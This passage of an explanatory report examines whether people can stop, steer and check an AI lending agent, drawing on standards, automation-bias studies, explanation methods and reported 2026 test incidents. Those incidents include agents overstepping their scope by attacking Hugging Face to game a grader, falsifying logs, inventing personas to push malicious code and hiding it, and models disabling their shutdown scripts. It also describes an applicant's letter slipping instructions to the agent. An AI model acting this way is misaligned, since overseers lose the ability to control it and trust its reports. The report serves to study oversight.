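For ten outcomes, with p and δ both at 5%, this comes to 104 tries from each starting point. Outcomes rarer than p can still be missed, which is tolerable for the tone of a letter but not for a stop command. If the loan agent's stop command failed once in a thousand uses, it would have a 98% chance of passing a test of twenty presses, and an assessor would need about 3,000 presses to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

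In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. They counted a model as fully controllable if it could reach every level, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of the starting prompts. None of the three managed this within five turns when the first request contained only the instruction. Two did when it also included five examples, although the models often overshot the target despite the feedback.

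Larger models did better, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. Leading models in 2026 are far more capable, so these scores may not mean much for a bank. The more useful finding is that the results varied widely with the model, the task and the prompt. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't transfer to a new setting, so a bank that relied on such a test would have to repeat it whenever the bank rewrote its instructions or the technology company updated the model.

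The analogy also fails because the two fields have different goals. A control theorist calls a system controllable if the operator can bring it into every state. The bank wants an authorised person to be able to bring the loan agent into a few safe states from any situation, including ones nobody foresaw. It does not want its officers, let alone its applicants, to be able to put the agent into any state they choose.

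### The international specification

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, have turned controllability into something closer to a design method for AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in an AI system's functioning. The definition comes from ISO/IEC 22989, their vocabulary of AI terms, which European standards bodies adopted as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023).

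A controller is an authorised human or another external agent. ISO/IEC doesn't specify who or what this should be. For the loan agent, it could be a loan officer, the technology company, or a program that detects suspicious patterns and cuts off the agent. The bank could therefore meet the definition even if no person could stop the agent in time, but this would not satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. This seems right, because an officer needs working controls to oversee the agent, although she may not use them.

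The word "external" in this definition also means that an AI system does not control itself. ISO/IEC treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and another that provides the control.

To be controllable, a system must be able to show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. Suppose the loan agent starts cutting the credit limits of customers who have recently moved house. The specification's terms describe what a loan officer needs to deal with this.

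A state is a stage of the system's operation, such as "working", "waiting for approval" or "paused". ISO/IEC recommends that every state mean something to the business, last long enough for someone to test it, be visible to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. A controller can observe the state by requesting information, receiving signals from the system or watching its physical behaviour. The loan officer might look up the last hour's limit changes or receive an alert that limit cuts have tripled. The agent has almost no physical behaviour to watch, so if the logs are wrong, she may learn of the fault from a customer complaint.

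A list of states is never complete for a deep learning system, because nobody can determine all of its possible outputs in advance. ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe. By that standard, an officer who can't tell what the agent is doing should treat it as unsafe, even if it is working normally.

A system can also fail to work as specified while remaining in a safe state. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI system that evaluates credit applications wrongly blocks a loan because it overestimated the risk. ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one without unwanted consequences. The applicant presumably did not want the refusal, so the designers have to decide whose unwanted consequences count.

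A **control point** is a part of a system's interface, such as a function or a physical switch, where someone can apply a control. The loan agent might have a pause command, a hold on outgoing mail and a way to revoke its access to the ledger of credit limits. The **span of control** is the set of control points that a controller can use for a particular purpose. To stop the wrongful cuts to credit limits and the letters announcing them, the officer needs control points for both the ledger and the mail program in her span. Her span was too narrow because the pause command did not stop the mail program.

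**Engagement, transfer and disengagement.** In an engagement of control, a controller takes over a set of control points, sometimes with a confirmation step. In a disengagement, a controller releases them. Together these make up a control transfer, which by itself changes only who controls those points. For example, the officer who takes over the ledger has not yet corrected any limits. The two steps must also be coordinated. If the officer engages before the agent disengages, both may write to the same customer's record. If the agent disengages first, the case may sit untouched while each side's log lists it as the other's responsibility.

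ISO/IEC notes that uncertainty can exist on both sides of a transfer of control. The officer may not know whether the agent's last change went through, and the agent may be unable to tell whether she has approved a pending case or is away from her desk. The cost of control includes the resources spent and the external effects. For the bank, these include the officer's time and the wait for applicants whose cases she has interrupted. ISO/IEC's ideal is a transfer within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with minimal interruption to either side.

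ISO/IEC describes how a system that fails to reach its intended state can return to its original state and retry. This is sensible after a failed software update but dangerous after a failed stop command, because the system would go back to running. If a bank's AI agent fails to stop on command, the bank would do better to cut off the agent's access to the ledger and the mail program.

ISO/IEC also calls the worst case the "out of control state", in which a system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. A broken connection can cause it. A lending agent whose stop channel is down is out of control in this sense even if it makes excellent decisions, and the fault may go unnoticed until someone needs to stop the agent.

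The specification covers both verification and validation, including functional and non-functional tests and retrospective validation. Verification usually means checking a system against its written requirements, while validation means checking that it serves its intended purpose. For example, if the pause command is required to block the ledger within five seconds, an engineer can verify this with a stopwatch. Validation might reveal that the requirement should also have covered the mail program.

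The model itself is harder to verify. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification in machine learning. An engineer therefore has no list of required behaviours to check. The controls around the model can be ordinary software with a specification, so the bank may be able to verify the stop mechanism even if it can't verify the model.

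### How many actions come before the stop?

Another ISO/IEC standard includes time in its definition of intervention. In the wording reproduced by arc42, a reference site on software quality, an operator should be able to intervene "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". How much time the operator has depends on how fast the system acts.

Suppose the loan agent takes 2 actions a second, counting everything from looking up an account to changing a credit limit. When a fault begins, the officer needs 30 seconds to detect it and 60 seconds to decide what to do, and the agent takes 5 seconds to halt after she presses stop.

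Actions before the stop = 2 × (30 + 60 + 5) = 190

Only 10 of these actions happen after she presses the button. An assessor who measures the time from the command to the halt would record five seconds, well within the 60 seconds the bank promised, and would miss the other 180 actions.

Only some actions do damage. If one in ten actions changes a credit limit, the fault affects up to 19 limits before the agent stops. The bank has several ways to reduce this number or make the changes easier to repair.

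| Design | Limit changes before the stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 19 | Officers have to find and repair them |
| Automatic halt as soon as a monitor detects the fault | 7 | False alarms also stop good work |
| Rate limit of one change every 30 seconds | At most 4 | The agent makes changes at a sixth of its normal pace |
| An officer approves every change in advance | None without approval | About twelve officers on duty at any time |
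| One-step restoration of old limits | 19, all restorable | No help to a customer whose card the shop has already declined |

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts, so a slow officer delays a change instead of letting it through. But the loan agent proposes 12 limit changes a minute, so if each decision takes a minute, the bank needs 12 officers working without a break. A single officer would have five seconds for each change and would probably approve nearly all of them. It makes more sense to require approval only for large changes, provided that someone also watches for large numbers of small ones.

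A rate limit gives the bank more time to stop a faulty agent only if it is lower than the speed at which the agent would otherwise act. The agent that cuts the limits of people who have moved house might do so at its usual pace, and a rate limit set at that pace would change nothing. To get down to four changes before the agent stops, the bank has to accept a much slower service. If the bank also caps each change at 500 euros, it knows in advance that those four changes cannot total more than 2,000 euros.

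**Reversible actions.** If actions are reversible, the officer can undo those she did not stop in time. If the mail program holds each letter for ten minutes, no letter written in the 95 seconds before the stop has been sent yet, and she has more than eight minutes to delete the first one. The delay barely inconveniences customers, so this is probably the least burdensome measure available to the bank. Changes to credit limits are harder to reverse. For example, if the agent wrongly raises a limit, the bank can correct the mistake only until the customer spends the money.

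**A supervisor with a safe fallback.** The Bureau of Indian Standards describes supervision functions that take over when they detect a safety problem. If such a function halts the loan agent without waiting for the officer, it eliminates the 60 seconds she would spend deliberating, and the agent takes only 70 actions before it stops. She then decides whether to restart it, which is less urgent. The supervisor also needs somewhere safe to send the work, such as a queue for the officers or a simple program that acknowledges applications without deciding them.

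All of these figures assume that someone or something notices the fault within 30 seconds. That is plausible for a sudden flood of cuts but not for a slow change. The Bureau of Indian Standards discusses data drift, in which the inputs gradually diverge from the training data. The loan agent's inputs might drift as more applicants earn their income from short contracts, and its decisions could get slightly worse each week without any one of them looking strange. If detection took a day, the agent would have taken 172,800 actions, and halting it a few seconds sooner would make little difference. Better monitoring would help more, as would having officers check a sample of decisions by hand.

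### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent can leave its work half done. Suppose the agent lowers a customer's limit and then writes to tell her. If the officer stops it between the two steps, the customer has a lower limit and no warning. ISO/IEC defines an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed to be either performed or not performed. The bank could apply this idea by storing the limit change and the letter together and releasing both or neither. Each stop would take slightly longer, but the officer would not have to work out which customers had their limits lowered without being told.

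Stopping the agent can also prevent people from correcting a mistake it has already made. If the halt blocks the whole ledger, the officer can't restore the 19 limits that the agent has already cut. She needs a way to block the agent's changes while still making her own.

Stopping the agent also stops its work. If it handles 1,000 applications a day and an officer can handle 20, the bank would need 50 officers to replace it. Without them, an applicant with a deadline for buying a house may lose the house because of a fault that had nothing to do with her application. The expected harm from letting the agent continue may still be greater, but the bank should compare the two harms before an emergency, not in the 60 seconds the officer has.

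Some systems can't be made safe just by switching them off. In the equation x₁′ = x₁ + u, x₁ keeps growing when the input is set to zero, because the system is unstable and only the operator's input was holding it in place. Similarly, a self-driving car that switches itself off in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state. It needs enough control to reach the hard shoulder. Stopping a loan agent is less risky, because a delayed decision is usually better than a wrong one, but reaching its safe state also takes some work.

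### Stopping, steering and accepting correction

The power to stop a system is different from the power to steer it. The bank can stop the loan agent without understanding the model, just by cutting the agent's connections to the ledger and the mail program. Steering usually works through the model. An officer who tells the agent to treat recent movers like everyone else depends on the model to interpret the instruction correctly and apply it to thousands of cases.

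The power to stop an AI system and the power to correct it can exist separately. Anyone running the language models in the formality experiment could have shut them down, including the model that never became fully controllable. TC260's separate term "interruptibility" covers the reverse case, an agent that officers can correct but not stop.

Steering is also harder to test. Engineers usually design safety measures so that each can be checked separately. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains that this does not work when the measures are part of the training data, because extra examples that reduce one risk may affect the handling of another. If the technology company retrained the model to stop penalising people who had moved, the retraining might also change how the model treated students or soldiers. Revoking the agent's access to the ledger would not change its scores in this way.

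People outside the system hold both of these powers, whereas corrigibility, the AI safety term for a disposition to accept correction, is a trait of the system itself. A corrigible loan agent would stop when told to and would not work around the officer's instructions, even if doing so would help it finish its task. This trait is valuable, but it is not the same as controllability. The bank most needs to be able to stop the agent when its training has gone wrong, and an agent that stops only because its training made it cooperative may fail to stop in that case.

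The disposition matters most when the agent can access the controls. TC260 summarised industry reports in which some models altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. If the loan agent can edit the program that enforces its pause command, the bank's ability to stop it depends on the agent leaving that program alone. The bank can reduce this dependence by running the stop mechanism on a separate system that the agent cannot access.

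An agent can also be too willing to accept correction. If a loan applicant wrote in her cover letter that the previous refusal was a mistake and that the agent should now approve the loan, an agent that accepted correction from anyone would obey her. ISO/IEC's definition requires a controller to be authorised, so the loan agent needs a reliable way to distinguish an officer's instruction from a sentence in an applicant's letter.

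## Does human control hold when it is tested?

Human control can fail because of the person or because of the AI agent. A loan officer with a working stop button may see no reason to press it, or the agent may leave its assigned task without any officer noticing. Psychologists have studied the human failures for decades, mostly by having people review one recommendation at a time. Good evidence about the agents was scarce until the summer of 2026, when several of them targeted real organisations during tests.

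### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The simplest way to measure automation bias is to give people advice that the experimenter knows is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor received six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations. Half of the doctors got only correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The doctors with correct advice scored 85% on average and the others 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because both groups had advice, the experiment measures the harm done by bad advice but not whether doctors would do better without any.

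Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced radiologists too, though less often than inexperienced ones. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

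In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, with the help of a statistical risk score. No matter how the researchers presented the score, participants couldn't judge its accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on it less when it performed badly. The participants weren't loan officers, but loan officers also get little feedback on their judgment, because a loan can take years to go bad.

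Some researchers have looked for automation bias and not found it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. People followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. The risk to the bank remains, because an officer who defers to a wrong score approves the wrong decision whatever her reason for deferring.

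How well people catch AI errors also depends on how the review is designed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged were more likely to let wrong suggestions through, presumably because flagging one meant more work. Similarly, a loan officer who can approve a limit change with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it has an incentive to agree with the AI. In the same study, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

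More overruling isn't always better, though. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where the people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. An officer who overrules an accurate agent may mostly be adding her own mistakes.

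### The argument that oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the lending experiment, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. The policies then do harm themselves. An agency that would have hesitated to use a flawed algorithm adopts it because a person will check the results. When the results are bad, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who at the bank would be the officer who had five seconds for each limit change.

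Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to show that the use is appropriate and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could review the case.

Other scholars accept much of the evidence but think oversight can be repaired. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs enough power over the system, enough insight into the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. The officer with five seconds per case lacks the insight, which the bank could fix by giving her fewer cases. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) argues that institutions should assume overseers are fallible and design oversight accordingly. A bank might do this by adding known errors to the queue to see whether its officers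 catch them.

These replies are compatible with Green's proposal, since a bank that plants errors collects the kind of evidence he asks for. His criticism applies most strongly to a rule that only requires a human to be present. It applies less to a stop button, because the experiments mostly test how people judge individual recommendations rather than whether someone who sees a strange pattern will shut the system down.

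### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into software through a specified flaw. Each agent was meant to work alone and without access to the open internet. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the incident. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers, obtained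 some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents seem to have wanted a better test score. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They soon worked out the answers by other means, but their messages show that they expected the automatic grader to check how they had got them. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. An AI model classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as interested in the grader, but Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its classifications closely. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's grader did not check how agents got their answers.

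At least some of the agents knew they were exceeding their assignment. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. During the break-in, another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request some data, and a third vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access.

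In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. They also found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts. A bank that supervises its loan agent through logs therefore needs logs that the agent can't alter.

The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, but it is hard to know what the others would have done if they had found the messages. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

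OpenAI's staff had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in a previous run of the same test. OpenAI reports that responders traced it to agents using a shared service as a message board, and that on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, the company took the service offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack reached Hugging Face's production systems four days later. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July.

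The alarm in June reached people who could have stopped the run, but they thought it could continue, so a faster stop button would have made no difference. It also barely helped in the stopping-time calculation for the loan agent. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. A bank could copy this rule with little downside beyond some unnecessary pauses.

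### The British test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident later that month. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks, with instructions to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took outside the test, on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

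| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Human review worked here, perhaps partly because a maintainer expects bad code from strangers. A loan officer who has just approved nine hundred sensible changes is less likely to expect a bad one.

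AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the test.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but as OpenAI notes in its account, nobody told the agents what they could and couldn't do with the internet. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and whether they thought it was all part of the exercise.

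The table overstates how much independent evidence there is. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The nine runs with Mythos 5 therefore do not represent nine separate decisions to leave the test.

### Astra

AISI's next set of results came from a full simulation with no real people or projects, and the cyber classifiers were off again. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, completed an attack on out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

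OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In the system card published with Astra's release, OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, cites OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one test and Astra never did. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering outside findings.

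Both sets of results could be accurate. The tests used different tasks, and completing an attack requires ability as well as willingness. If Sol tries as often as Astra but usually fails, it will look better behaved in AISI's count. Astra would then be no more inclined to misbehave than Sol, but still more dangerous to leave unsupervised. It would also mean that a "stays in scope" score from one test can't be applied to another.

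Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company is unlikely to drop a launch without a serious reason, so the decision is some evidence that the problem was real and that OpenAI had not solved it. But a bank can't learn from the decision how often the model exceeded that scope or under what conditions.

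### Bad settings or a bad tendency?

The July incidents can be read as configuration errors, in which someone set impossible tasks, switched off the filters, left a route to the internet and forgot to write down the rules. There is real evidence for this reading. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case an "outlier scenario" and reports that, in preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software it uses for its products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

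However, AISI saw some agents go outside the test even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The rate also varied by model. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none. The shared accounts and the uneven errors in the prompts make this comparison rough.

The most telling evidence comes from training. OpenAI's review of its records found that models had earned rewards for probing and exploiting their surroundings, for instance when a tool they needed was missing. This behaviour became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Because the model had already learned the habit in training, the settings of a test in July can't explain it.

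The two readings are compatible, because a disposition can exist without showing itself everywhere, just as glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. Training seems to have given the agents a tendency to get the task done by whatever route was open, and the settings gave them the opportunity to act on it. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction fits this well, since it shows that the tendency existed and that ordinary product settings can do a lot to hold it back. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), an apt term because a genie grants a wish by means the wisher never had in mind. These cases can be explained without assuming that the agents were hostile to anyone.

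How often this happens in ordinary use is much less certain. The hundredfold figure is preliminary and comes from the company whose products it concerns. The closest thing to a rate comes from OpenAI's simulation of internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Socket reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol, or about one in 740. These were coding tasks inside an AI company, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in lending. But if the bank's agent handled 1,000 applications a day and was flagged at Astra's rate, its officers would face a serious case every day or two, among hundreds that were fine. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the officers would miss some of the serious cases.

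Most of the loan agent's tasks are possible, but some won't be. For example, the bank might tell it to clear the queue by Friday when one applicant's tax return is missing and she isn't answering her mail. The agent could pass the case to an officer, or it could look for the return in records it isn't authorized to open. To find out which it would do, the bank can give it such a case with dummy records, keeping its normal instructions and safeguards in place. The bank should repeat the test many times before trusting the result.

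## What must be disclosed or explained, and how can an explanation be checked?

A loan officer can't correct an agent without some idea of what it did and why, and an applicant can't contest a refusal if nobody tells her the reasons. People use "transparency" for both needs, and for others. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, suggest asking what information a company should publish, for whom, and what decisions that information might inform. For the loan agent, these questions lead to four different things to disclose or explain.

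| What | Who needs it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | Applicants and customers | Decide whether to apply, or ask for a person |
| Documentation of the system | The bank, regulators and assessors | Judge whether the system suits the job and what to test |
| An explanation of one decision | The refused applicant, and the officer who reviews her case | Contest the decision, correct it or apply again |
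| Insight into the model's inner working | The developer, researchers and some assessors | Find faults that the model's outputs don't reveal |

None of these replaces another. The bank could publish two hundred pages about its agent without telling the applicant why it refused her. Of the four, notice takes the least effort to provide and is the easiest to check, since an assessor only has to apply for a loan and see whether the notice arrives.

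### What AI companies disclose

The bank's documentation depends heavily on what the technology company tells it about the rented model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such companies disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other people build products on. The index, now in its third edition, scores companies out of 100 using 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

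The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information by hand and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, those two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

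The average in 2024 was 58, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many indicators and made several others stricter. Some companies clearly did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025, though it still finished among the top three. The scores are also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models assessed, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced.

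A high score on the index doesn't mean that a model is safe. A company can earn the point for publishing its risk tests even if the results are bad. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into reporting.

The individual indicators would be more useful to the bank than the total. The bank probably has little use for water consumption figures, but it badly needs a change log, because any update to the model could invalidate the bank's tests. It should also want to know how much the training data overlapped with the developer's own tests. If the model saw the questions in training, a good score may reflect memory rather than skill. No company in the index adequately disclosed this overlap.

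Companies still mostly decide what to disclose according to their own priorities. Four US senators have introduced a bill that would require companies to disclose what data their models collect and what safeguards they have, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. Companies would have to update these disclosures whenever they release a new model or substantially change an old one. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules.

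### The woman who couldn't get a phone contract

In Europe, a person has a stronger claim to an explanation of her own case than to general documentation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false.

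In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to automated decisions a genuine right to an explanation. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

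The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, which conflicts to some extent with the requirement that it be intelligible. An explanation short enough for most people to understand will usually leave out details they would need to check it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it had given the woman for each factor, and a list of scores covering a whole year, so that she could check the calculation for consistency.

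A data protection authority or a court may therefore have to do the checking. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which would include a refusal the loan agent sends by itself. The bank probably couldn't get around this right by having an officer click "confirm" on every refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already treated a credit score as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

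### Dividing a score among its inputs

Before the bank can put reasons in a letter, it has to find them. One common method comes from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, and the same formula can divide a score among the facts that went into it, which engineers call features. The share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

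Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are revealed, so the last bracket is the change in score when i is revealed too. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in score from revealing feature i, over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

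Suppose the loan agent uses only income and debt. With neither, it gives an applicant a score of 0.2, the average for all applicants. With only her income it gives 0.5, with only her debt 0.3, and with both 0.8.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Income therefore receives 0.4 and debt 0.2, which add up to the 0.6 gap between her score and the average. Shapley values always add up in this way, and no other method does so while also meeting a few reasonable conditions, such as giving equal shares to features that contribute equally. The computation required grows quickly with the number of features. Two features form only four groups, but thirty form more than a billion, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of the groups.

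Now suppose the bank lends only to people who score at least 0.85, so it refuses her. Both of her Shapley values are positive. They explain why she scored higher than the average applicant, but she wants to know why she was refused. To explain that, the bank would have to compare her with someone else, such as a typical approved applicant, and the Shapley formula doesn't determine whom to choose.

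### Why an exact attribution may not give a cause

A model that needs both income and debt can't run on debt alone, so the software has to fill in an income. It might draw one from all applicants, or only from applicants with similar debt. Both methods seem reasonable, but they can lead to different explanations.

Suppose a model reads only income. Half of the applicants are well paid and score 0.8, and the other half score 0.2, so the average is 0.5. All the well-paid applicants have little debt, and all the others have a lot. A well-paid applicant scores 0.3 above the average, and the software divides this difference between income and debt. If it draws incomes from all applicants, it assigns 0.3 to income and nothing to debt. If it draws incomes only from applicants with the same level of debt, it assigns 0.15 to each, because low debt implies that the applicant is well paid.

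Both calculations are exact, and both add up to 0.3. But the model never used debt, so debt can't have caused the score. A bank that used the second calculation would tell applicants that their debt mattered, even though changing it wouldn't affect their score. The second calculation describes what someone could infer about the likely score from an applicant's debt, rather than how the model produced the score.

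Even the first calculation describes only the model. If postcode has a large Shapley value, the model relies on postcode, but this doesn't show that living in a particular area makes anyone less likely to repay.

### The smallest change that would have helped

A refused applicant often cares more about what would have got her the loan than about how much each part of her application contributed to her score. To give her such a counterfactual explanation, software searches for an altered application, as close as possible to the real one, that the model would have approved. The letter might read: "If your monthly debt payments had been 300 euros instead of 450, we would have approved your application."

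In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU court said it could be appropriate to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

Counterfactuals are also unusually easy to check. An assessor resubmits the application with 300 in place of 450 and sees whether the agent approves it. She doesn't need to understand the model, and she can repeat the test for thousands of letters.

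But each refusal usually has many counterfactuals. Another 400 euros of income might also have been enough. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the bank weighs a euro of income against a euro of debt. Some changes, such as being ten years younger, are useless to the applicant, and others may embarrass the bank. If a different postcode would also have got her the loan, a letter that mentions only her debt is true but leaves out what she would most want to contest. So an assessor should also try changes that the letters don't mention.

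A counterfactual doesn't guarantee a future decision either. If the technology company updates the model while the applicant is paying off her debt, the bank may refuse her again.

### Do models admit what influenced them?

Because the loan agent runs on a language model, a much simpler way to get a reason is to ask the agent for one. The model will nearly always produce a plausible paragraph. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and a bank might be tempted to paste a summary of it into the letter.

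Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding hints to questions. They give a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. Then they ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions that influence.

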